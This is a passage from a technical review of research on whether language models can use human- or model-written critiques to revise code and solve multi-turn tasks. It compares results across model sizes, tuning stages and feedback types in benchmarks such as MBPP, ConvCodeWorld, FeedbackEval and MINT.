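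This evidence on the threshold covers only one model size. Akyürek and colleagues mention in a footnote that only the largest GPT-3 could handle refinement, which agrees with the word-removal test, but they give no scores for the smaller models. None of these papers measures how the benefit of human critiques changes with model size.

### Self-written critiques since 2022

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested criticism as a separate skill by asking models to analyze answers to mathematics, coding and general questions and then judge whether each was correct. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing, and even the best struggled to judge their own answers. The models were also less accurate critics on the problems where they were least certain of the answer, which is often where they most need a critique. Still, having models check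 their answers before submitting them removed an average of 9.55% of the errors on mathematical word problems.

Model-written critiques have improved a great deal since then. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, the reverse of the 2022 result on summaries. But these critiques were meant to help people evaluate code, so the preference doesn't show that a model would revise better with them.

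Small models can now benefit from their own critiques, at least on some tasks. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tests self-correction on reasoning problems with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a separate critique step improved their refinements in most settings. The natural control for such claims is still direct refinement, in which a model revises without a critique. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) uses this control with Qwen3, a family of open models, and subtracts the score without a critique from the score with one. The critic in this comparison is always the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to test whether even a weak critic improves a second attempt.

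The control is harder to interpret with reasoning models. A model asked only to revise may criticize the draft in its chain of thought before it writes the new version, so withholding the critique no longer means, as it did in 2022, that the model revises without one.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) separates the ability to write critiques from the ability to use them by varying the critic and the reviser independently on a set of writing tasks. When the draft and the reviser stayed the same, a judging model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions didn't reliably follow them more closely or improve more. When revisers of different sizes received identical critiques, the larger ones followed them more closely and improved their texts more.

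## Code repair from written feedback, from 6 billion parameters upward

A computer can check a revised program by running it, whereas deciding whether a revised summary is better than its draft takes judgement, and judges miss things. Programmers write *unit tests*, short checks that call a function with a known input and compare the result with the right answer. A repair succeeds if the revised program passes all of them.

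Unit tests accept any program that works, so a model can't lose a point over a stray comma as GPT-3 could in the word-removal test. The score is still all or nothing, so a revision that fixes one of two bugs usually earns zero. A model may also pass the tests by ignoring the draft and writing a new solution. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the critique, and experiments on code need a control as much as any others.

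Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. The standard score, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* tries passes every test. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number of programs, *n*, for each task, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

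C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, so the fraction is the probability that a random choice of *k* includes no working program. The final score is the average over all tasks. If 3 of 30 programs work, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 72%. Pass@1 approximates the success rate for someone who asks for one correction, and pass@10 matters only to someone who can test ten programs and keep the one that works.

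### A counterexample with 6 billion parameters

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest early evidence against a threshold near 100 billion parameters. The researchers used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, pretrained on text and code. They planned to train it by imitation learning from language feedback, so they first had to check that it could use a critique.

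The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. CodeGen-Mono generated 30 programs for each problem, and for 321 problems none of the 30 worked. For each of these 321 problems, paid annotators chose one failed program, preferably one that looked easy to fix, and wrote a critique and a corrected version. Chen and colleagues kept 195 cases in which the corrected program passed the tests, the critique was accurate and the correction changed less than half of the program.

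One task is to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The failed program sorts the list and adds up the first three numbers, even if some are negative. The critique describes this error and the fix, which is to ignore negative numbers and zero. The repaired program has one extra line that filters them out.

CodeGen-Mono revised each failed program twice, once with the matching critique and once with a critique of another program, which the researchers assigned by shuffling the critiques.

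| Critique in the prompt | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Of this program | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Of another program | 0.4% | 4.0% |

The shuffled critiques stand in for a no-feedback control, which is needed because luck alone accounts for some repairs. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 30 times in a row more often than not, and then has an 18% chance of at least one success in its next ten tries. Luck and the worked example in the prompt would help with a shuffled critique too, so they can't explain the gap of almost 10 points at pass@10. The model must have used the critiques' information about the particular program. The gap may somewhat overstate the critiques' benefit, because an unrelated critique can mislead. A model given a critique about negative numbers for a problem about dates might have done better with no critique, a condition the experiment didn't include.

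The scores are still very low, even though the critiques were accurate and annotators had chosen the programs as easy to fix. The model failed on 86% of the problems even with ten tries, and a single try succeeded 2% of the time. Its recovered share over the shuffled control is 10% at pass@10 and less than 2% at pass@1. The experiment shows that a 6-billion-parameter model can use critiques, but this one was too unreliable to depend on for revisions.

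The choice of problems explains part of this. Removing an insult from a sentence requires only copying the rest, whereas CodeGen-Mono had to repair programs for problems it had failed to solve in 30 attempts. It may have understood many critiques but been unable to write the code. Size was probably not the main obstacle, because a copy that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 44 repairs did far better.

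### Better critics for the same model

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) varied the source of the critique but kept the same reviser. They used Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model wrote a program, and if it failed its tests, a critic explained why in words and the first model wrote a repair. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions, and from APPS, which includes harder problems from job interviews and programming competitions.

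Their control was to spend the same number of tries on new programs written from scratch. When the models wrote their own critiques, repair was barely worth the trouble. GPT-4 did at most 8% better on APPS than it did with new programs. Even this depended on how it divided its tries. Ten drafts with one repair each gave a pass rate 5% higher than the control, while two drafts with ten repairs each gave one 3% lower. (These are relative differences, not percentage points.)

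Results improved when a stronger model wrote the critiques. Olausson and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain Code Llama's failures, and GPT-4 explain GPT-3.5's. In every pairing, repair with the stronger model's explanations beat both self-repair and the control. On HumanEval, Code Llama also improved more with GPT-4's explanations than with GPT-3.5's. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama could therefore act on better critiques than it could write, as could GPT-3 in Akyürek and colleagues' list-sorting task.

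GPT-4 repaired its code better with human critiques than with its own. Sixteen participants critiqued 40 of its failed programs, two people per program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each critique. GPT-4 also wrote two critiques of each program and 25 repairs for each of those.

| Repairs that passed | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4's critiques | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
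| With human critiques | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |
| Human result divided by GPT-4's | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recovered share | 34% | 33% | 11% | 29% |

Olausson and colleagues emphasize that the ratio rises with difficulty, which suggests that GPT-4's critiques fall further behind human ones on harder problems. But even with a person's explanation, 85% of the repairs on competition problems failed. Some of those explanations may have been poor, but many of these repairs require a new algorithm, which an accurate description of the fault doesn't supply.

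Accuracy explains much of the human advantage. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two of the human critiques contained code or pseudocode, so the participants weren't simply giving away the answer. Chen and colleagues found similar problems in an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5's critiques of CodeGen-Mono's failed programs. Of 50 sampled critiques, 14% identified nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant.

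### Different sizes of the same model

Neither experiment compares model sizes within one family. The best such comparison is in *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). It tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems, many requiring calls to several software libraries. After each failed attempt, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The score is the share of problems solved by the end.

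The feedback has up to three parts. The model always receives any compiler errors, which concern syntax. It may also receive the program's results on either the first three tests or all of them. The third part is a critique that GPT-4o writes as either a novice or an expert. The novice critique mostly restates the error messages and guesses at the cause. For the expert critique, GPT-4o compares the program with a correct solution. Han and colleagues took this method from MINT, an earlier benchmark.

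The table shows four of the ten conditions, with the recovered share over the first draft in brackets.

| Model | First draft | All test results | Test results and novice critique | Expert critique, no test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 21.8% | 23.0% (2%) | 30.5% (11%) | 61.7% (51%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 28.4% | 30.0% (2%) | 41.1% (18%) | 69.0% (57%) |
| Code Llama 34B | 28.8% | 35.8% (10%) | 44.6% (22%) | 80.0% (72%) |
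| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 37.5% (4%) | 48.2% (20%) | 82.8% (73%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6% | 46.1% (8%) | 56.6% (26%) | 85.4% (75%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 40.0% (13%) | 51.8% (30%) | 80.9% (72%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 64.8% (36%) | 70.8% (47%) | 86.7% (76%) |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0% | 45.3% (20%) | 54.3% (33%) | 75.9% (65%) |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 32.9% | 47.5% (22%) | 57.9% (37%) | 84.4% (77%) |

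Larger models recover a larger share in every family and every condition, with no sign of a threshold. With expert critiques, Code Llama's share rises from 51% to 57% to 72% as the model grows. DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters does slightly better than Code Llama with 34 billion, so training differences matter at least as much as a fivefold difference in size.

Model size matters less when the critique explains how to fix the program. With test results alone, the larger Llama recovers almost three times the share that the smaller one does, but with an expert critique the two are only 4 percentage points apart. A test result shows that the program returned the wrong list, and the model has to find out why, whereas an expert critique might specify the fix, such as reversing the comparison in the sorting loop. Small models seem to be much worse at diagnosing a fault than at making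 a change that has been described to them. Even the novice critiques helped, although they contained little that wasn't in the error messages. For the small DeepSeek-Coder, seeing all the tests instead of three made almost no difference without a novice critique (37.5% and 37.7%), but raised its score from 43.3% to 48.2% with one.

The expert critiques are unusually good because the critic can see the answer. Han and colleagues checked whether the critiques passed the solution on. About 2.5% mentioned the reference code. GPT-4 solved 97.9% of the problems after one round when it received that code directly, compared with 70.0% after an expert critique. The critiques therefore weren't copies of the solution, though they could still describe it in words. The study also has no control in which a model revises ten times without a useful critique. Compiler messages alone raised scores by at most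 0.4 points, but this is hardly a control because most drafts had no compiler errors to fix.

In a second version of the benchmark, every model revises the same drafts. At each round, it gets the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama's latest program, with feedback on it, instead of its own previous attempt. With expert critiques, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 80.9% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter one 85.9%. The two DeepSeek-Coders solved 81.3% and 83.2%. The gaps stay small with identical drafts and critiques, so the small models' good results don't come from having made mistakes that were easier to fix.

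Some smaller models did worse when given several kinds of feedback at once. When Qwen1.5 32B received all the test results along with the expert critique, its score fell from 75.9% to 57.1%, while the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 84.4% to 87.2%. Han and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be easier to distract. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved with the extra information, so size can't be the whole reason. Han and colleagues also tried a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder but dropped it because it couldn't follow the conversation format. Any minimum size in these results is below 6.7 billion parameters.

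### Repair from error messages alone

The gap in diagnosis also appears in newer models. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models only the raw error message after each failure and allowed four repair attempts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval and from 55.6% to 71.6% on a cleaned-up part of MBPP, so it fixed 30% and 36% of the problems it had first failed. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters fixed 61% and 71%. The two models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference.

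Arimbur concludes that models with 8 billion parameters can now repair code without special training, whereas earlier studies found that weaker models gained little or needed fine-tuning. The pass rates support this, with two reservations. The rates aren't adjusted for what new attempts without feedback would have achieved, the control that made self-repair look so weak in 2023. Some of the MBPP gain may also come from clarifying the task. Chen and colleagues found MBPP's descriptions ambiguous enough that they added a test to each one, but Arimbur's models saw only the function's signature and description before their first attempt, so an error message could clarify the task as well as reveal a bug.

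The same experiment includes two mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Both use 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 16 experts and Maverick has 128. If total parameters mattered more for repair, Maverick should fix a larger share of its failed first drafts. It did on MBPP (74% against Scout's 52%) but not on HumanEval (52% against 58%), where Maverick had only 21 failed drafts, too few for a reliable comparison.

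### Reasoning models

There is some evidence that reasoning training helps most with diagnosis. Han and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and a version fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The ordinary model initially scored 47.6% and the reasoning version 46.1%. With all the test results, the reasoning version reached 72.7% and the ordinary model 67.7%, closing 49% and 38% of their respective gaps to a perfect score. With expert critiques, the ordinary model did better, reaching 84.6% against 82.0% for the reasoning version. The reasoning version also had twice the maximum output length and a slightly different sampling setting, so these differences may not be due to reasoning training alone.

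Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, tested DeepSeek-R1 itself against four models without reasoning training. Their 572 tasks come from HumanEval, CoderEval (functions from larger projects) and SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from GitHub). For the first two sources, they produced faulty programs by swapping operators, asking a model to insert subtle errors, or collecting a model's own mistakes. All five models tried to repair the same faulty programs.

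Each model had one attempt with each type of feedback. Minimal feedback is a fixed message that the code is wrong and needs fixing, so it can serve as the no-feedback control. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of critique, one with access to the correct solution and one without. Mixed feedback combines the minimal message, the compiler messages, the test results and the critique written with access to the solution.

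| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.4% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Compiler messages | 47.7% | 51.6% | 56.0% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| Test results | 55.8% | 61.8% | 66.9% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| Critique, solution not in view | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Critique, solution in view | 62.2% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 58.9% | 59.8% |
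| Mixed | 61.8% | 66.3% | 71.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Recovered share: test results over minimal | 7% | 10% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Recovered share: critique with solution over minimal | 21% | 17% | 21% | 23% | 22% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with every type of feedback, and Dai and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning improves repair from feedback. However, DeepSeek-R1 was better at programming than the other models, but not noticeably better at using a good critique. It already had most of its lead with the minimal message. When the critic knew the solution, DeepSeek-R1 recovered 21%, about the same as GPT-4o and Qwen and slightly less than GLM-4.

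It did recover the largest share from test results, as the reasoning version of Llama had done. This is only weak support, because with 572 tasks each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and DeepSeek-R1's results varied by more than that between experiments. In a later experiment with up to three rounds of repair, it scored 91.6% in the first round on HumanEval with minimal feedback, compared with 81.4% in the original test.

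Every model did worse with critiques written without access to the solution than when told only that the code was wrong. In one case, the program passed too many arguments to a function. The test results identified the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The critique written without the solution raised several other issues, and the model responded with a more complicated program that had the same fault. The critique written with the solution named the faulty call, and the repair worked. All five models also did worse with compiler messages than when told only that the code was wrong, perhaps because many of the messages concerned style or unused variables and distracted from the bug.

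### Comments from code reviewers

In ordinary software development, much written feedback comes from colleagues who review a change before it becomes part of the program. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) uses the term *code revision* for the task in which a model receives code and a reviewer's comment and has to produce the revised code. Reviewers write for colleagues who know the project, so their comments can be terse or vague.

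Clearer comments help even a small model. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compares original comments with two rewritten versions, using the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder to revise the same code with the same settings. The model's revisions were more accurate with the rewritten comments. Accuracy was measured by exact match with a reference revision and by CodeBLEU, which scores similarity to the reference, so a revision that works but differs from the reference can lose points.

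This experiment used only one model size. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares Anthropic's models as reviewers rather than revisers, and reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote better code reviews than the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms fell by 92% when the study used only real code changes and left out artificially planted bugs. The real changes were longer, which may explain much of the fall, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as FeedbackEval, where most of the bugs are artificial. It is still unclear how large a model has to be to act on a real reviewer's comment, and whether reasoning helps.

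### Small models against GPT-4

ConvCodeWorld also tested the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which allows a comparison with a leading model of that year on the same problems. With expert critiques, GPT-4 solved 89.7%, a recovered share of 81%. DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion recovered 73% and 72%, close to GPT-4 and above the 64% of GPT-4o, which had a higher starting score. A score that gives less credit for later solutions implies that the small DeepSeek-Coder needed about as many rounds as GPT-4 on the problems it repaired.

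With test results alone, GPT-4 recovered 45%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-Coder and 13% for Llama. By 2024, small models were therefore nearly as good as GPT-4 at carrying out a detailed critique, but far worse at working out the fault themselves. Their gains over CodeGen-Mono are harder to measure, because CodeGen-Mono had one attempt at each repair, or ten independent ones, on problems it had already failed 30 times. The newer models had up to ten rounds with fresh feedback, on problems they might have failed only once. Unlike CodeGen-Mono, they had also been instruction-tuned, and these experiments can't separate the effect of that tuning from the effect of better pretraining.

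## MINT, 2023: model size and instruction tuning in multi-turn tasks

Separating the effects of tuning and pretraining requires comparing the same pretrained model with and without tuning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made seven such comparisons with MINT, a benchmark of tasks that a model solves over several turns.

### Five turns with tools and a simulated user

MINT has 586 tasks from eight older test sets. They are 316 reasoning problems (mostly in mathematics), 136 short programming problems, and 134 household tasks in a text-only simulator, such as putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. Wang and colleagues left out problems that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns.

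In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then either runs Python code or proposes a solution. It can also use the code to search Wikipedia in the reasoning problems, or to move around and handle objects in the household tasks. It has five turns and can propose two solutions. If the first is wrong, it receives the message "Your answer is wrong."

In the feedback condition, GPT-4 plays an expert user and comments after every turn. It sees the conversation so far but not the correct solution, and its instructions are to guide the model without revealing the answer.

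One problem asks for the product of the three roots of *x*³ − 3*x* − 5 = 0. For a cubic with leading coefficient *a* and constant term *d*, the product is −*d*/*a*. GPT-3.5 used the correct formula but substituted 5 for *d* instead of −5, so its program printed −5. GPT-4 commented that this was good and that the model could submit it, but the answer was wrong. GPT-4 then commented that the formula should have been (−1)³*k*/*a*, which is the same formula with another letter, but it also included the calculation with the right numbers, (−1)³ × (−5)/1. GPT-3.5 ran this in its third turn, got 5, and submitted the correct answer in its fourth.

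### Measuring the gain from feedback

The measure is a difference between two success rates:

gain from feedback = success within five turns with comments − success within five turns without them

The run without comments is a control. It has the same tasks, tools and number of turns as the run with comments, and the model gets the same two chances to propose a solution and the same message after a wrong one. In the cubic problem, GPT-3.5 would have learned in either run that −5 was wrong, and the control accounts for the possibility that it might have corrected the sign without a comment.

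The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the advice, because GPT-4 also judges the work before the model submits it, which can keep the model from wasting one of its two proposals. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of these judgments on GPT-3.5 by reducing each comment to a verdict of good or bad. The verdicts alone raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 2.7 points, compared with 15.1 for the full comments, so most of the gain came from the explanations in the comments.

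### Gains by size and training stage

GPT-4's comments raised the success rates of all 20 other models, by between 1.7 and 17.2 points. When GPT-4 commented on its own work, its success rate fell by 0.7 points. The table shows the open models, with the recovered share over the control. Code Llama and Lemur are versions of Llama 2 further pretrained on code, and Vicuna is Llama 2 instruction-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

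| Model | Training | Without comments | With comments | Gain in points | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Pretrained | 9.7% | 14.7% | 4.9 | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Preference-tuned | 7.3% | 9.0% | 1.7 | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Pretrained | 14.5% | 23.2% | 8.7 | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | Preference-tuned | 11.9% | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Pretrained | 26.4% | 35.3% | 8.9 | 12% |
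| Llama 2 70B | Preference-tuned | 17.9% | 26.6% | 8.7 | 11% |
| Code Llama 7B | Pretrained | 4.3% | 16.2% | 11.9 | 12% |
| Code Llama 7B | Instruction-tuned | 8.7% | 25.9% | 17.2 | 19% |
| Code Llama 13B | Pretrained | 18.4% | 31.9% | 13.5 | 17% |
| Code Llama 13B | Instruction-tuned | 14.5% | 22.4% | 7.8 | 9% |
| Code Llama 34B | Pretrained | 28.2% | 42.7% | 14.5 | 20% |
| Code Llama 34B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1% | 27.3% | 10.2 | 12% |
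| Lemur 70B | Pretrained | 26.3% | 33.8% | 7.5 | 10% |
| Lemur 70B | Instruction-tuned | 37.0% | 43.7% | 6.7 | 11% |
| Vicuna 7B | Instruction-tuned | 12.6% | 21.7% | 9.0 | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | Instruction-tuned | 8.4% | 10.4% | 2.1 | 2% |

The gain rises modestly with size in both pretrained families and in the preference-tuned Llama 2 models. There is no sign of a size threshold, since Code Llama with 7 billion parameters already gains almost 12 points before any tuning.

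The instruction-tuned Code Llamas don't follow this pattern, since the smallest gained the most. About 10 of its 17 points came from the household tasks, where comments raised its success rate from 17% to 63%. Comments may be especially useful there because they can identify the next action. The pretrained 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 84.3% of the household tasks with comments, the same rate as GPT-4 without comments. On the reasoning problems, it solved only 30.4%, compared with GPT-4's 67.4%.

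In six of the seven pairs, the tuned version gained less than the pretrained one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of tuning generally hurt the ability to use feedback. In the word-removal test, the larger instruction-tuned GPT-3 models also scored slightly below the untuned ones. However, each success rate in MINT has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, and the tuned and pretrained versions' gains differ by less than one point for Lemur and the largest Llama 2. Lemur's tuned version also recovered about the same share as the pretrained one and ended 10 points ahead of it. The evidence that tuning hurts is mainly that most of the differences are in the same direction.

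It is harder to say which kind of tuning was responsible. Meta's preference-tuned Llama 2 models were instruction-tuned first, so their scores reflect both. Vicuna allows a partial check because it starts from the same pretrained model and was instruction-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. At 7 billion parameters, Vicuna gained 9.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the pretrained model and 1.7 for Meta's preference-tuned one. Lemur's instruction tuning also used ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues speculate that Vicuna and Lemur benefited from training data with several turns, whereas most instruction tuning used single requests.

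A later experiment supports part of this explanation. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question at the end of a conversation and again on its own, and GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. For an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the answer from the conversation won only 30.1% of the time. After further training on 10,000 synthetic conversations, it won 42.9% of the time, though the model's scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following fell by about 5 points each. Larger models did no better. For Llama 3.1, the answer from the conversation won 40.2% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 36.5% with 70 billion. The earlier turns in this test are related questions rather than critiques, so the experiment shows that training on conversations helps with conversations in general, but the benefit may not extend to using feedback.

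### When the format fails

Vicuna seems to contradict the trend with size, since the 13-billion-parameter version gained only 2 points and the 7-billion one gained 9. The likely cause is that Vicuna often writes a backslash before an underscore, which is a syntax error in Python. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in about 15% of the conversations in a public dataset of the kind Vicuna was trained on.

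Without comments, the larger Vicuna did this in 87% of the household tasks and 90% of the programming problems, compared with 1% and 11% for the smaller one. Several household commands, such as the one for opening a container, have an underscore in their names. With comments, the smaller model's success rate on the household tasks rose from 29% to 65%, while the larger model's fell from 8% to 5%. On the reasoning problems, where the habit was less common, the larger model gained 5.4 points and the smaller one gained nothing.

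In one programming problem, GPT-4 pointed out the backslashes in Vicuna's programs after each of four failed attempts. After each of the first three comments, Vicuna apologized and wrote that it should remove them, but its next program still contained them. It left them out only in its final answer. It also kept changing the program's logic in response to the same comments, but these changes could not affect the score while the program failed to run. A format error can therefore look like an inability to use feedback.

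The instruction-tuned 34-billion-parameter Code Llama had a similar issue. In every programming problem, it marked its code with a tag from its training instead of the one MINT requires, so MINT couldn't run the code. It gained 4.3 points less than the pretrained version overall, and about 2.4 points less when the programming problems are left out. But format can't fully explain the effect of tuning, because the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter version rarely used the wrong tag and still gained 5.7 points less than its pretrained counterpart.

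Format errors can also make a model look better at using feedback than it is. In one problem, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama had to detect nested brackets, but its program checked only whether the brackets were balanced. GPT-4 commented on both the wrong tag and the faulty logic. The model first resubmitted the same text. After a second comment, it corrected the tag and wrote that it would check for nesting, but left the program unchanged. In an easier problem, correcting the tag alone could have turned a failure into a success, which the measure would have counted as a gain from feedback.

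*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known report of a small model failing to refine its work, has the same ambiguity. In it, a single model wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it, for up to four rounds. This worked on most tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier version of Vicuna with 13 billion parameters could write drafts, but its critiques often broke the required format. Even when the researchers supplied a correct critique, the model often repeated its draft or continued with an invented conversation.

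Madaan and colleagues suspect that the prompt caused Vicuna's failure. It taught the procedure through worked examples, while Vicuna had been trained on conversations. They give no scores for Vicuna and tried no other small model, so the result is little evidence about the effect of size. Vicuna did fail differently from the stronger models, though. Among 35 cases in which the stronger models failed to improve a draft, 94% involved a mistaken critique and only 6% a good critique that the model applied badly.

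A weak model's critiques may also contain nothing to act on. In *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023), a Flan-T5 model had to explain why its answer to a question about a designer and a janitor was wrong. It repeated a clause from the question almost word for word.

### Small models in 2025 and 2026

The models in MINT are now three years old. The closest successor to its control is in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model has up to ten attempts at a problem. After a wrong attempt, it receives either another model's comments or, in the control, only a request to revise. The tasks are olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, linguistic puzzles and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

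Much of the improvement over ten attempts came without any feedback. In mathematics, the models' average rose by 20.7 points without feedback (the control), by 24.7 when they commented on their own work, and by 36.9 with comments from whichever model helped them most. The next table compares the control with the best critic for tuned models from two families.

| Model | Mathematics: control | Best critic | Recovered share | Programming: control | Best critic | Recovered share |
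|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1% | 28.3% | 19% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.9% | 46.7% | 31% | 13.7% | 36.5% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 51.8% | 36% | 14.5% | 45.9% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22.3% | 41.6% | 25% | 19.5% | 41.6% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 40.0% | 65.4% | 42% | 65.3% | 76.4% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.4% | 68.0% | 51% | 64.6% | 77.0% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 61.7% | 72.5% | 28% | 71.9% | 86.7% | 53% |

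Even the smallest models benefit from a good critic, and the recovered share rises with model size except at the last increase in size in mathematics. Picking the best critic after the fact slightly inflates all the models' results. The three Llamas gained nothing from their own comments in mathematics, where each did at least as well in the control. They seem able to follow critiques much better than those they can write, as the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama could in 2023.

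Some of the improvement may again come from formatting. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters solved only about 12% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt, hardly more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but later reached 61.7% without any feedback. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump on the second attempt can come from formatting or the test setup. The limit on output length may have cut off long chains of thought before the answer. On the grid puzzles, the control is not a fair comparison for every model. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters began at about 10% in the control but at 53% in the runs with feedback, before it had received any.

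Cupiał and colleagues also paired every model with every critic. They found that which model received the comments explained 80% to 96% of the variation in improvement, depending on the task, while which critic wrote them explained at most 13%. They conclude that the ability to act on feedback is the main bottleneck. But they measured improvement from the first attempt, so their results include whatever each model would have gained by retrying without comments.

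Larger models also end up with higher scores in other recent tests. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Klissarov, Cook and colleagues gave three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 several rounds of comments on hard problems. The larger Gemini models generally did better, and GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even on a mathematics test where the two started with almost the same score. These scores also include the benefit of extra attempts. In *InterFeedback* (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text, the 8-billion-parameter Fuyu corrected 24.1% of its errors with comments from GPT-4o, and most models corrected less than half of theirs.

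Extra attempts can account for all of the improvement. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did best on a set of puzzles when they could simply continue from where they had stopped, although Gemini did equally well with one kind of detailed feedback. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles, even with feedback. A model that weak at a task can score zero even if it understands the feedback.

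*In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that models incorporate feedback less well in later turns, partly because of the accumulated dialogue. Cupiał and colleagues avoided this buildup by showing each model only the latest round. When they let Gemma 4 models see five rounds, average accuracy over the ten programming attempts rose by 12 points, and most of the gain came from pairs where the critic was the better programmer. So a longer history can help if the critic uses it to notice repeated mistakes.

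### Comments that contain the solution

In the cubic problem, GPT-4's comment left GPT-3.5 only the arithmetic to do. GPT-4 could solve 69.5% of MINT's tasks by itself, so it could easily have revealed much of the solution in other tasks too, despite its instructions. A gain from such a comment shows that the model can carry out an explicit correction, but not that it could have used a vaguer critique from someone who didn't know the answer.

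Some of MINT's results suggest that GPT-4's knowledge affects how useful its comments are. When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4 the correct solutions, GPT-3.5's gain from the comments almost doubled in programming, from 9.6 to 18.4 points, but rose only from 13.4 to 16.9 in reasoning. In the household tasks, comments written with the solutions did more harm than good, perhaps because GPT-4 compared the model's actions with a sequence the model had already departed from. Without the solutions, GPT-4's comments were about as useful as people's. In a test on 113 conversations, GPT-3.5 went on to succeed 33.6% of the time after a comment from GPT-4 and 32.7% after one from a person.

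Later researchers have tried to measure how often critics leak the solution in their comments. Klissarov and colleagues gave the critic the correct solution, then searched its comments for it by matching text and by asking another model. They found it in 0.3% of cases. Cupiał and colleagues also used a model as judge and found leaks in at most 5% of comments, with the lowest rates when the critic hadn't seen the answer.

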